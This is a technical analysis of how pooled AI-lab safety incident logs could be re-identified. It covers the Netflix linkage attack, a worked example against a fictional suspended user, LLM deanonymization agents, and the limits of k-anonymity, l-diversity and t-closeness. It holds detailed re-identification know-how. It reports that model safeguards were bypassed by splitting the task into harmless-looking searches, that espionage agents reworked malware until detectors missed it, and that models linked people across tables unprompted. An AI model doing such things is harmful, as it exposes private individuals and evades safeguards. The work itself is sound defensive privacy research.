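Sweeney could look for an exact match because birth dates don't vary between sources. Most outside facts are less reliable because people misremember dates and leave things out. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, designed an attack that tolerates such errors and tried it on about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 Netflix subscribers. Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had published the ratings with dates but no names for a contest to improve its recommendations.

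Their rule gives each subscriber in the data a score for every film that the attacker knows the target rated, and adds the scores up:

score = sum over known films of w × (e^(−|rating difference| ÷ 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| ÷ 30))

w = 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

The printed formula omits the minus signs and the absolute values, but without them the rule would not reward close matches. An exact rating and date get the full score, and a date that is 30 days off still gets 37 per cent of the score for the date. The weight w makes obscure films count for more. With natural logarithms, it is 0.22 for a film that 100 people rated and 0.09 for one that 100,000 people rated.

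The highest score isn't necessarily the right answer, especially as Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers and the target might not be among them. So Narayanan and Shmatikov added a test, which they called eccentricity:

stand-out = (best score − second-best score) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

If the result is below 1.5, the attacker abstains. To check this test, the researchers ran the attack on a subscriber, then deleted that subscriber's record and ran it again. With high probability, the attack found the record when it was present and returned no match when it was gone.

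The attack singled out 99 per cent of subscribers using eight known ratings, even with two of them completely wrong and the dates up to 14 days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68 per cent. Without any dates, an attacker who knew eight films outside the 500 most popular, and was wrong about two, could single out 84 per cent.

The researchers also tested the attack on the public IMDb ratings of a few dozen people. Two of these people matched a Netflix record, with stand-out values of 28 and 15, while nearly everyone else scored no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the sample was too small to give a success rate. If the matches are correct, a handful of public ratings revealed a private viewing history from which the researchers could guess a person's politics and religion.

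As with phone records, adding more people helps only a little. In Narayanan and Shmatikov's analysis, the number of facts an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the number of records. Each known hour cuts the candidates in the example pool by a factor of 864, so making the pool ten times as large would raise the number of hours the attacker needs to know by only about 0.3.

### Where the outside facts come from

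Users who complain publicly supply some of the details that an attacker can match to a log. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 people complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), and probably few Russian passport holders there have had a paid Claude plan and a ban. On 7 November a ChatGPT user wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that the company had deactivated their account that day. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), an article on a VPN review site, reports that the user had the most expensive personal plan and belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity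 specialists. These details give an attacker the date, the product and the user's likely profession.

Companies' own misuse reports are more precise. Anthropic says in its September report that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anyone with a log that included those accounts could search it for that cluster. Investigators also match accounts to outside reports. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an October case study on phishing, notes that someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

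Court filings can quote a defendant's prompts with their dates. An attacker can use breach dumps, the stolen databases that criminals publish or sell, to find the name and address behind a nickname or phone number. One group in Anthropic's report had merged several French breaches, including about 400,000 telecom records, into a searchable service. An employer's network logs record when each member of staff connected to a model's website. These logs don't show whether a safeguard fired, but they help to rule people out. A link to a shared chat may reveal more than any of these, since the chat can include the refusal and sometimes the user's name.

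Each lab can name the people behind its own rows, and some labs also hold data on other companies' users. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations with their own users, including names and email addresses, into Claude. Operators of proxy services, which resell access to models, often save their customers' exchanges and sell them to other developers. Buyers get text, and perhaps timestamps, that they could match to a shared log.

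### Who would try

Researchers have carried out most of the known attacks. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 that had actually re-identified people, and researchers were responsible for 11 of them. Most wanted to prove that an attack was possible. The likely attackers on a safety log have other motives:

- A curious employee at a company that receives the log may want to look up one person, such as a former partner or a neighbour. The employee already knows a good deal about the target, so one or two times may be enough.
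- A rival lab may want to know which large customers have trouble with a competitor's filters. Its own user records would help it to recognise people and businesses that use both services.
- A government can order a telecom company or a lab to hand over account records, so it can turn a short list of candidates into a name without any clever statistics. Dissidents have the most to fear from this.
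- A journalist needs only one person but has to be certain, and will make phone calls.
- The flagged user may want to find out what the labs know.

Flagged users can find their own entries most easily, because they know exactly what they did and when. A safety log also contains things they don't know, such as the risk category, the severity score and whether a human looked at the case. Netflix told its customers that finding their own ratings wouldn't be a privacy problem because they already knew them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to these details. A criminal could use them to work out which accounts to abandon. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. A group like that would presumably read a shared incident log for the same purpose. It could also trip a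 harmless filter at chosen times to find its account codes later.

### An attack on the example pool

Suppose that Rita, a user in Portugal, posts under her own name. On 4 March she complains that Lab A's chat app has just refused to help her. On 9 March she complains about another refusal, and on 12 March she writes that Lab A suspended her account that morning. She never says what she asked for. The attacker has the example pool and assumes that each refusal happened within the three hours before her post about it.

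Lab A has about 133,000 accounts. Assume that 2 per cent of them are in Portugal and that the lab suspends 5 per cent of all accounts over the 90 days, or about 74 a day. Assume also that a typical suspended account had six blocked replies in the two weeks before its suspension. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the chance that another suspended account had a blocked reply in a given three-hour window is about 6 × 3 ÷ 336, or 5.4 per cent.

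The attacker now applies a simplified version of the Netflix rule, in which each fact either fits an account or doesn't. If 60 per cent of events are blocked replies, about 280 accounts fit each refusal, so each refusal has a weight of 0.18. The suspension date has a weight of 0.23 and the country 0.13.

| What an account matches | Score | Other accounts that match by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension date, both refusals, Portugal | 0.71 | 0.004 |
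| Suspension date and both refusals only | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| Suspension date, one refusal, Portugal | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Suspension date and one refusal only | 0.41 | 7 |

Rita's account scores 0.71, and the runner-up will usually score 0.41. Nearly all of Lab A's accounts match nothing, so the standard deviation is only about 0.022 and the gap between the top two scores is about 14 standard deviations. The attacker can then read every row under Rita's code, including the risk category she kept to herself.

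The Netflix threshold of 1.5 would be too low here, though. The scores vary so little that an account stands out by nearly 6 even if it beats the others only by being in Portugal. If Lab A had left Rita's rows out of the pool, an attacker who used 1.5 would blame somebody else about 28 per cent of the time. A threshold of 10 cuts that to under 1 per cent, but the attacker would then have to abstain in about 30 per cent of the cases where the target is in the log. A careful attacker would accept abstaining that often, but someone with a grudge might not.

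The outcome also depends on how many accounts a real lab suspends. Anthropic banned 11.4 million Claude accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's transparency figures. With 63,000 candidates instead of 74, about 180 others would fit both refusals, and three or four of those would be in Portugal. The attacker would need to know about a third refusal, which would reduce the expected number of other matches in Portugal to 0.2. A pool that covered only serious misuse would be closer to the invented figures. According to the same article, 42,000 appeals succeeded, so a log that kept the original rows would contain tens of thousands of accusations that Anthropic had withdrawn.

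### Naming a customer or a lab

The same method works on organisations, which often publish better auxiliary data than people do. Suppose a company runs a customer-service bot on Lab B's API and posts on its status page that the bot stopped working at 14:10 on 6 March. If Lab B suspends accounts at the same rate as Lab A and one suspended account in 20 uses the API, a ten-minute window contains 0.03 suspended API accounts on average. A suspended API account in that window almost certainly belongs to the company, and the account's rows show what the company's customers were trying to do. Anthropic's report describes a company whose stolen key attackers used for about three weeks. Anyone who knew of the theft could find that company's account just as easily, because it would show a sudden run of hacking flags that ended when someone cancelled the key.

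Replacing the labs' names with codes wouldn't hide them for long. Each lab recognises its own rows, so in a pool of three it only has to tell the other two apart, and one public fact can be enough to do that. A sudden cluster of 5,380 accounts in Singapore and Japan, at the time Anthropic gave for the Moonshot campaign, would reveal which code stood for Anthropic. The other two labs would then know whose fraud figures were whose.

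### The argument that the risk is overstated

Some privacy researchers think stories like these exaggerate the danger. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, argues that the voter roll did not identify Weld. It listed 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so Sweeney couldn't have known from it whether an unregistered man in the same zip code shared Weld's date of birth. Barth-Jones puts the chance that one did at about 35 per cent. The match was convincing because television had shown Weld collapsing at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis. An ordinary patient would have been much harder to identify.

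That is a fair criticism of the voter-roll story, but it gives little reason to think incident logs are safe. A user who posts about a ban reveals that a record probably exists and roughly when the company made it, as newspapers did for Weld. People missing from the outside data matter more when an attacker starts from a row in the log and has to rule out everyone who didn't post.

The review by El Emam and colleagues is the main statistical evidence on the sceptical side. The 14 attacks it covered re-identified 26 per cent of records on average, but many were small, and the plausible range ran from 5 to 48 per cent. Only two targeted data that the publisher had prepared to a recognised standard. In one of these, a US government test on about 15,000 hospital records, the attackers correctly identified two people, or 0.013 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that published attacks may be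 a poor sample, since failed attacks are less interesting to publish and criminals don't disclose theirs. They mention an unconfirmed story about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. A later correction disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all the researchers did paid consulting on de-identification. These interests don't change the counts, but they are a reason to read the conclusions carefully.

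The 0.013 per cent figure doesn't carry over to a pooled log. The government test followed the Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which removes every part of a date except the year, along with account numbers and other unique codes. An incident log that met this standard would have no usable times and no pseudonyms. Even if the rate applied, about 50 of the example pool's 400,000 accounts would be re-identified.

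For *Global healthcare fairness* (2022), Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues searched five years of coverage from more than 10,000 US media outlets. They found 186 stories about re-identification, of which 23 covered an actual case, and none of the 23 involved health data. Over the same period, thieves took the health records of nearly 100 million people in ordinary data breaches, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022). A break-in at an AI lab would probably also expose more people than a linkage attack on the shared copy of its log. But news searches can only find publicized attacks, and an insurer or intelligence agency that had matched records would have no reason to announce it.

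Other work suggests that the hospital evidence is less reassuring than it looks. *Risks to Patient Privacy* re-identified patients in statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary's *Re-Identification Attacks* reviewed 220 papers and reported a rising number of successful attacks across all kinds of data. According to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, Deborah Peel of the campaign group Patient Privacy Rights worries about commercial databases, which can supply the fields that a publisher has removed.

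The sceptics' best remaining argument is that linkage takes too much effort. Barth-Jones doubts that a lone attacker would track down every man of about 50 among the 35,000 people in Weld's zip code, and few people would read thousands of forum posts to find one Rita. Language models weaken this argument because they reduce the effort of searching.

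## How have language models changed re-identification?

Language models have made free text usable for linkage attacks. An AI agent can read a redacted passage, look for matching people on the web and suggest a name within minutes, often for a few dollars or less. There is much less evidence of a change for logs that contain no text.

### Why text was hard to link

An incident log may include text such as an investigator's narrative of what a group did, a reviewer's note explaining a decision, or an excerpt of the conversation that a lab attached with the names removed. Suppose the reviewer of the Icelandic row in the example pool wrote: "Says they study salmon viruses at a university and need this for a grant report due in April. Probably legitimate."

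The note contains no direct identifier, and the attacks on film ratings and card payments could not have used it, because they needed data in columns and the note is free text. To identify the researcher, someone would have to read the note, guess what sort of researcher it describes, search staff pages and publications, and check each candidate. Skilled investigators can do this, but Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous accounts stayed largely safe because investigators saved that effort for high-value targets.

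### Matching text to people at scale

In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues automated the work. Their pipeline keeps the structure of the Netflix attack but uses language models at each stage:

1. Extract: a model reads what an account has posted and writes a short profile covering things like job, city, education and interests.
2. Search: another model converts every profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and the program retrieves the closest candidates.
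3. Reason: a model reads the shortlist and picks one candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the attacker ranks the matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

The main test used 987 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. They reported recall (the share of people the attack finds) at fixed levels of precision (the share of its answers that are right).

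| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical scoring, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the full pipeline found about 445 of the 987 accounts and made four or five mistakes. The classical method found one. It was at a disadvantage because its only input for each person was a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, but classical methods usually have this problem with text.

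The pipeline did much worse when it had less information to match. In a second test on film discussions by 9,781 Reddit users, recall at 99 per cent precision was 2.8 per cent. It was 17 per cent for people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both halves of the data, and 1.2 per cent for people with only one film in common. A one-line reviewer's note is closer to the one-film case.

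As with the film ratings, a larger pool of candidates gave little protection. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000, and the researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would be about 45 per cent with a million. Merging three labs' logs would therefore hide few people whose notes are distinctive.

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most. The researchers partly avoided this bias in a third test by splitting Reddit users' histories into two periods a year apart and looking for the later half of each history among 10,000 candidates. The attack matched about a third of users at 99 per cent precision. However, two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that somebody keeps separate on purpose.

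### Redacted interviews

Some of the best evidence comes from 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, which Anthropic redacted and published in December 2025. They included 125 interviews with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes using an agent to search for the publications behind the 24 scientist interviews that seemed to mention published work. The agent found the correct publications for six. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, and the others narrowed the interviewee down to a list of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards didn't prevent it, because the task can be split into searches that each look harmless.

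The agent gave seven matches its highest confidence rating. Li rejected one after reading the transcript, because the project it described was probably still under review. No participant has confirmed any of the other six, though the overlap in methods, timelines and technical language was substantial.

Interviewees had criticised colleagues, doubted their own skills and described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic told Li that the interviewees had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". People whom a safeguard flags have not consented to the release of their raw transcripts.

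Lermen and colleagues repeated the attack on 33 of the scientists. They judged that their agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six with a third agent, but it is impossible to tell whether these are the same six that Li identified.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reports a more modest result from an attack on all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced confident answers for 124, but 60 of those named the data set itself as the source and three named a business. After repeated runs to weed out unstable answers, 43 interviews (3.4 per cent) had a consistent match. That is perhaps the best available guide to what happens when an attacker goes through a large set of redacted texts without picking the easy ones, though it would miss anyone the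 agent couldn't find consistently.

### How AgentDoxx tests search agents

Since nobody outside Anthropic has the interviewees' names, researchers can't count the people an attack missed. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they knew. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about their work. A model used those pages to write an interview for each person, and Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges did no better than chance at telling the synthetic interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

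The researchers gave the interviews to 15 set-ups of commercial and open-weight models and asked them to name the interviewees. Most could run up to ten web searches, with results from the source forum blocked. The five best set-ups correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company can't stop the attack by training its own model to refuse such requests. Three open-weight models also identified 15 to 28 per cent of people without searching, using what they had learned in training.

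These rates describe people with a public profile, most commonly journalists, filmmakers and chief executives. Averaged over the set-ups, the share identified confidently and correctly was 51 per cent for professors and 6 per cent for actors, probably because a professor's research area and publications are easier to look up. A biologist in a log of biological misuse would resemble the professors in this respect.

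On 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, used web search to name 42 per cent of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 per cent. Some of the gap reflects the choice of model rather than a year's progress, because GPT-4.1 mini is a small model without extended reasoning, but Terra still named 86 per cent with its reasoning turned off. A lab that shares redacted notes can't recall every copy, so it has to consider what future models could identify.

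### What redaction achieved

Wen and Li used the same 143 interviews to test defences against 12 of the set-ups:

| Defence | Characters changed | Average success of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redact the phrases a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
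| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model to protect privacy | none | 21.6% |

Masking entities is the usual method for large releases of text, but at least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews after masking. A job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. False details worked better than masking, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still identified the person. False details would also make a safety log useless as evidence.

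Instructing the models to protect privacy appeared to work best, but a lab can't control the instructions in an attacker's software. Even when the models obeyed and gave no name, their searches had already found the person's name in 37 per cent of cases.

Rewriting can do better if it targets the details an attacker would use. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents had matched to people. After entity masking, agents still identified between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the attacking model. The researchers then had a web-searching model list the details that identified each person, and another model rewrite those passages. That left between zero and seven identifiable. The rewritten interviews kept 72 to 76 per cent of the links between who the interviewees were and what they said, compared with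 96 per cent after masking. A method that swaps words randomly enough to meet a strict mathematical guarantee left nobody identifiable but preserved none of those links. Li and colleagues offer no guarantee for their own method against a stronger model.

A lab could at least test its notes before sharing them. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that runs a chosen attack on documents whose subjects are known, then uses the results to list possible people for each new document. The lists include the right person at a rate the lab chooses, such as 90 per cent. If the list for a reviewer's note has three people on it, the lab should cut the note. The guarantee covers only the attack and the pool of candidates that the lab tested, and the lab has to recalibrate when a new model comes out.

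### Agents with only times and places

Incident logs can leave out text, so a study of location data is a useful comparison. In a June 2026 feasibility study, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each one's real home and workplace. AI agents received only the coordinates and times, and could search public sources.

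The researchers searched manually and judged that 25 of the 43 volunteers could be identified unambiguously. The agents named 18 of those 25 (72 per cent, or 42 per cent of all the volunteers) and gave one wrong name. An attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average, without supervision. In a 2007 study, a researcher using address look-ups and a phone directory named about 5 per cent of 172 drivers.

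The sample was small, the agents ran only once per person, and the simulated positions were probably tidier than real ones. But the researchers hadn't selected volunteers for their visibility online. People in a public residential register were easier to identify, and the agents often stopped at apartment blocks, where many households share an address.

### How false matches multiply

Most of these tests use targets who can be found. In the Hacker News test, every person had a matching account. Many people in an incident log would have no public profile that resembles their record, so precision would fall below the 99 per cent reached in that test.

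Suppose an attacker runs the pipeline on notes about 10,000 flagged accounts, and only 100 of the account holders have a profile to find. At the tested recall, it would identify about 45 of them correctly. The pipeline named the wrong person for roughly one target in 220. If that rate held for the 9,900 people without a profile, it would add about 45 false names, and half of its identifications would be wrong. The attacker can reduce these errors by raising the confidence threshold, but would then find fewer people. In their Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could keep 90 per cent precision while finding about 9 per cent of the people with a match.

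When agents in AgentDoxx had the right person in their search results but chose another answer, they named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time.

### What carries over to a log without text

The example pool has no home addresses, and an attacker can't match a country and a risk category to a public register. An agent that knows only the hour of an event still can't tell it apart from hundreds of others, because better reasoning cannot separate rows that are identical in every field it knows.

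For records in columns, language models mainly save the attacker from writing a program, though agents can also make somewhat better use of partial facts. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers, with errors in the attacker's ratings and dates. Given two known ratings, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the classical method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three methods were right at least 97 per cent of the time.

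Language models save more work on gathering the auxiliary data. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers from openly available sources and did as well as professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers' median estimate was that a dossier would take a person 30 hours to produce. Some agents inferred a person's time zone from the times of their public code changes. An attacker could compare that time zone with the hours when an account is quiet in the logs.

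Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent. At that price, an attacker would spend $1,000 to $4,000 to look into 1,000 people who, like Rita, complain about suspensions. The attacker would match them to the log using the same scoring rule as before.

Language models can also link records when nobody intends it. Ko and colleagues gave agents two invented tables of ten records each, with one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question that needed both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person without being asked in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25 per cent. The models made the link as often with tables of start times and access events as with tables of personal traits. An instruction to protect privacy cut the average to 7 per cent or less for every model tested, but scores on the task fell by 5 to 10 points.

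An analyst who asks an agent to explain a rise in fraud, and gives it both the shared log and the company's own customer records, creates the same situation, although 400,000 accounts are far harder to compare than ten records.

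## Why does k-anonymity fail for incident logs?

Most linkage attacks need a row or a trace that fits only one person. K-anonymity, the best-known rule for making rows look alike, limits how confidently an attacker can attach a name to a row, but the attacker may still learn why a lab flagged someone. To meet the rule, a lab must also remove much of the detail that makes a pooled log useful.

### The rule, applied to ten rows

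A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) proposed the rule as a defence against the kind of match that exposed Governor Weld. The data holder decides which columns an attacker might know from elsewhere, then coarsens those values (a country becomes a continent) or deletes them until the table meets the rule, leaving the sensitive columns unchanged.

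Here are ten rows from the example pool, each from a different account:

| Row | Time | Lab | Country | Risk category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 08:14 | A | Brazil | Fraud | 2 |
| 2 | 4 March, 13:05 | A | Chile | Fraud | 3 |
| 3 | 7 March, 20:51 | A | Brazil | Fraud | 2 |
| 4 | 9 March, 02:33 | A | Peru | Fraud | 4 |
| 5 | 12 March, 15:18 | A | Argentina | Fraud | 2 |
| 6 | 16 March, 11:27 | C | Ireland | Fraud | 2 |
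| 7 | 18 March, 09:02 | C | Norway | Malware | 3 |
| 8 | 19 March, 23:41 | C | Iceland | Biological misuse | 4 |
| 9 | 24 March, 14:45 | B | Spain | Fraud | 1 |
| 10 | 28 March, 18:10 | C | Denmark | Harassment | 2 |

Treat time, lab and country as quasi-identifiers. Every row is unique by time alone. To reach k=5, the labs can delete the account codes, cut times to half-months and replace countries with continents. Rows 1 to 5 now match, but row 9 came from a different lab than its neighbours, so the labs also have to delete the lab from rows 6 to 10:

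| Rows | Time | Lab | Region | Risk category (severity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1–15 March | A | South America | Fraud (2), fraud (3), fraud (2), fraud (4), fraud (2) |
| 6–10 | 16–31 March | Deleted | Europe | Fraud (2), malware (3), biological misuse (4), fraud (1), harassment (2) |

The Reykjavik biologist's colleague, who knew the country, the lab and the evening, now finds five rows that fit. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) notes that an attacker who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers can't pick out that person's row with confidence above 1/k. This helps because a business customer can no longer match its own request times to the log.

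K-anonymity's guarantee depends on two assumptions that don't hold for incident logs. Sweeney assumed that each row belongs to a different person, but forty rows from one account's script would satisfy k=40. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* avoids this with a definition that counts people instead of rows, though labs can usually count only accounts. Sweeney also assumed that the data holder can tell which columns outsiders know. In a log, those columns vary by user. For example, Rita posted about her suspension, so "action taken" is a quasi-identifier for her.

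Deleting the account codes was also necessary, because otherwise each account's whole sequence of rows would have to match those of at least k−1 other accounts. Without the codes, analysts can no longer recognise repeat offenders.

### When everyone in a group has the same category

All five South American rows have "fraud" as the reason for the flag. This makes a homogeneity attack possible because anyone who knows that Lab A flagged a Chilean acquaintance in early March learns the reason without knowing which row is the acquaintance's.

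It can happen by chance. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, imagined a table of 60,000 people with three possible sensitive values, unrelated to the other columns. Groups of five would give 12,000 groups, of which about 148 would contain only one value, exposing 740 people. Incident categories are less evenly spread, and one kind of scam may dominate a region or a product:

| Share of fraud among a region's flags | Chance that a group of five is all fraud |
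|---|---|
| 30% (the pool's average) | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The groups most likely to leak are therefore the ones where a trend is strongest.

### When the attacker can rule categories out

The European group has four different categories, which looks safer. But the biologist's colleague knows what the biologist does for a living. Suppose the colleague thinks that, for this person, the biological row is 50 times as likely as any one of the other four:

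| Category | Rows in the group | Chance from the table alone | Chance once the colleague considers the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 1 | 20% | 93% |
| Fraud | 2 | 40% | 4% |
| Malware | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Harassment | 1 | 20% | 2% |

The colleague now knows as much as the original log would have revealed, including the severity score of 4. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a background-knowledge attack. Their example is a Japanese hospital patient whose group's records list only heart disease and viral infections. An attacker who knows that heart disease is rare in Japan concludes that the patient has a viral infection.

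Occupation is probably the most useful background knowledge for attacking an incident log, and many people publish theirs. The colleague's conclusion could still be wrong, since biologists also set off fraud filters.

### Stricter rules for the sensitive column

Privacy researchers responded with rules about the sensitive values in each group. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which requires at least l "well-represented" values per group. In the simplest version, that means l different values. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread:

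−Σ p × log(p) ≥ log(l), where p is each value's share of the group

The European group has four different categories but passes the entropy test only up to l=3, because fraud appears twice. The South American group fails both versions for any l above 1. The labs would have to merge it with rows from another region or period to fix this.

A group of records with diverse sensitive values can still reveal information about its members. Li and colleagues, in their paper on t-closeness, describe 10,000 test results for a virus, 1 per cent of them positive. A group that is half positive and half negative has the greatest possible diversity, yet it raises each member's apparent chance of infection from 1 to 50 per cent. Diversity also gives little protection when the values are similar. If a group's diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, a reader learns that everyone in it has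 a stomach complaint. A group with flags for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders would reveal just as much.

Their alternative, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. If every pair of categories counts as equally different, their distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Assume that the pool's other 18 categories share the remaining 70 per cent of events equally. Then:

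| Group | Different categories | Distance from the pool | What an attacker can conclude about a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five South American rows | 1 | 0.70 | Certainly fraud |
| The five European rows | 4 | 0.62 | 20% chance of biological misuse, 5,000 times the pool's rate |
| 400 rows that include all 40 biological events and otherwise match the pool | 20 | 0.10 | 10% chance of biological misuse, 2,500 times the pool's rate |

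The 400-row group would pass a strict test of t=0.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure, which treats a rise from 1 to 11 per cent the same as a rise from 40 to 50 per cent.

A smaller t gives more protection, but it also removes the patterns analysts are looking for. If every group must resemble the whole pool, analysts can't use the log to see that fraud is concentrated in one country or that a new kind of malware request appeared in one product. Li and colleagues accept this limit because an attacker exploits the same patterns.

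### Too many columns

Coarsening works on the ten-row extract because the extract has only three quasi-identifiers. *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Aggarwal, 2005) examines what happens to k-anonymity as the number of columns grows. Suppose labs coarsen every column to two equally common values, and the columns are independent. With d columns there are 2^d combinations, so each of N rows matches about N ÷ 2^d others.

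For 300 million people, Aggarwal's formula puts at least two people in nearly every occupied combination at 25 columns, in about 13 per cent of them at 30, and in 0.4 per cent at 35. The example pool has only a million events, so it reaches the limit sooner:

| Two-value columns | Other events with the same values, on average | Events that reach k=5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31 | Practically all |
| 17 | 7.6 | 95% |
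| 18 | 3.8 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| 24 | 0.06 | Practically none |

A log has fewer columns than this, but most of them have more than two values. The pool's fields allow 16 million combinations of values, the same number as 24 two-value columns. If the labs kept the account codes, each further row from the same account would add the equivalent of about 17 more two-value columns.

Real events cluster, which makes their records easier to keep anonymous. In Aggarwal's tests on 10,000 artificial records, tightly clustered data kept more rows anonymous than evenly spread data, but the share still fell quickly as columns were added, and beyond 45 columns almost no record had even one match. Aggarwal also proved that better grouping can't avoid the problem when the columns are independent and evenly distributed. As columns increase, a record's nearest neighbour becomes almost as different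 from it as its farthest, so merging any two records loses nearly all the detail that distinguishes them.

If events were spread evenly, the example pool could keep lab, country, category and week, with about 26 events per combination, but not much else. Rare categories would fail k-anonymity even with only those four fields.

### Two tables about the same person

Suppose that Labs A and B don't merge their logs, and each publishes its own 5-anonymous table. Jonas, who lives in Sweden, has an account at each lab, and a co-worker knows that both labs flagged him in early March. Each table has one group for the Nordic countries in that period:

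| Lab A's group | Lab B's group |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Malware |
| Fraud | Malware |
| Harassment | Sexual content |
| Privacy violation | Election interference |
| **Extremism** | **Extremism** |

Each table on its own leaves four possible categories for Jonas. If the labs flagged him for the same thing, combining the tables leaves only extremism. The attack doesn't need account codes, so using different codes at each lab doesn't prevent it.

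Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, tested an intersection attack on two sets of US census records. This attack compares separately anonymised datasets that contain some of the same people. They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people appearing in both samples, and made each sample k-anonymous separately, treating occupation as the sensitive column. At k=5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in the first set and about 60 per cent in the second. The first set had 14 occupations and the second had 247, which explains at least part of the difference. An incident log with 20 categories is closer to the first set in this respect.

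Suppose that in the example pool 30 per cent of events are fraud, the other 19 categories share the rest equally and every group has exactly five rows. Two groups containing the same non-fraud user would then have only that user's category in common about a quarter of the time. Real software often makes groups larger than the minimum, which lowers the risk. The attack also fails, or gives a wrong answer, when someone trips different filters at different labs. A user refused by one model may ask another for something else, whereas patients usually take the same illness to two hospitals.

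The stricter rules reduced exposure in Ganta and colleagues' tests but left a considerable share of people vulnerable. They also made the groups much larger. In the census dataset with 247 occupations, groups averaged 45 people at k=10, about 450 with l-diversity at l=5, and close to 1,300 with t-closeness at t=0.4.

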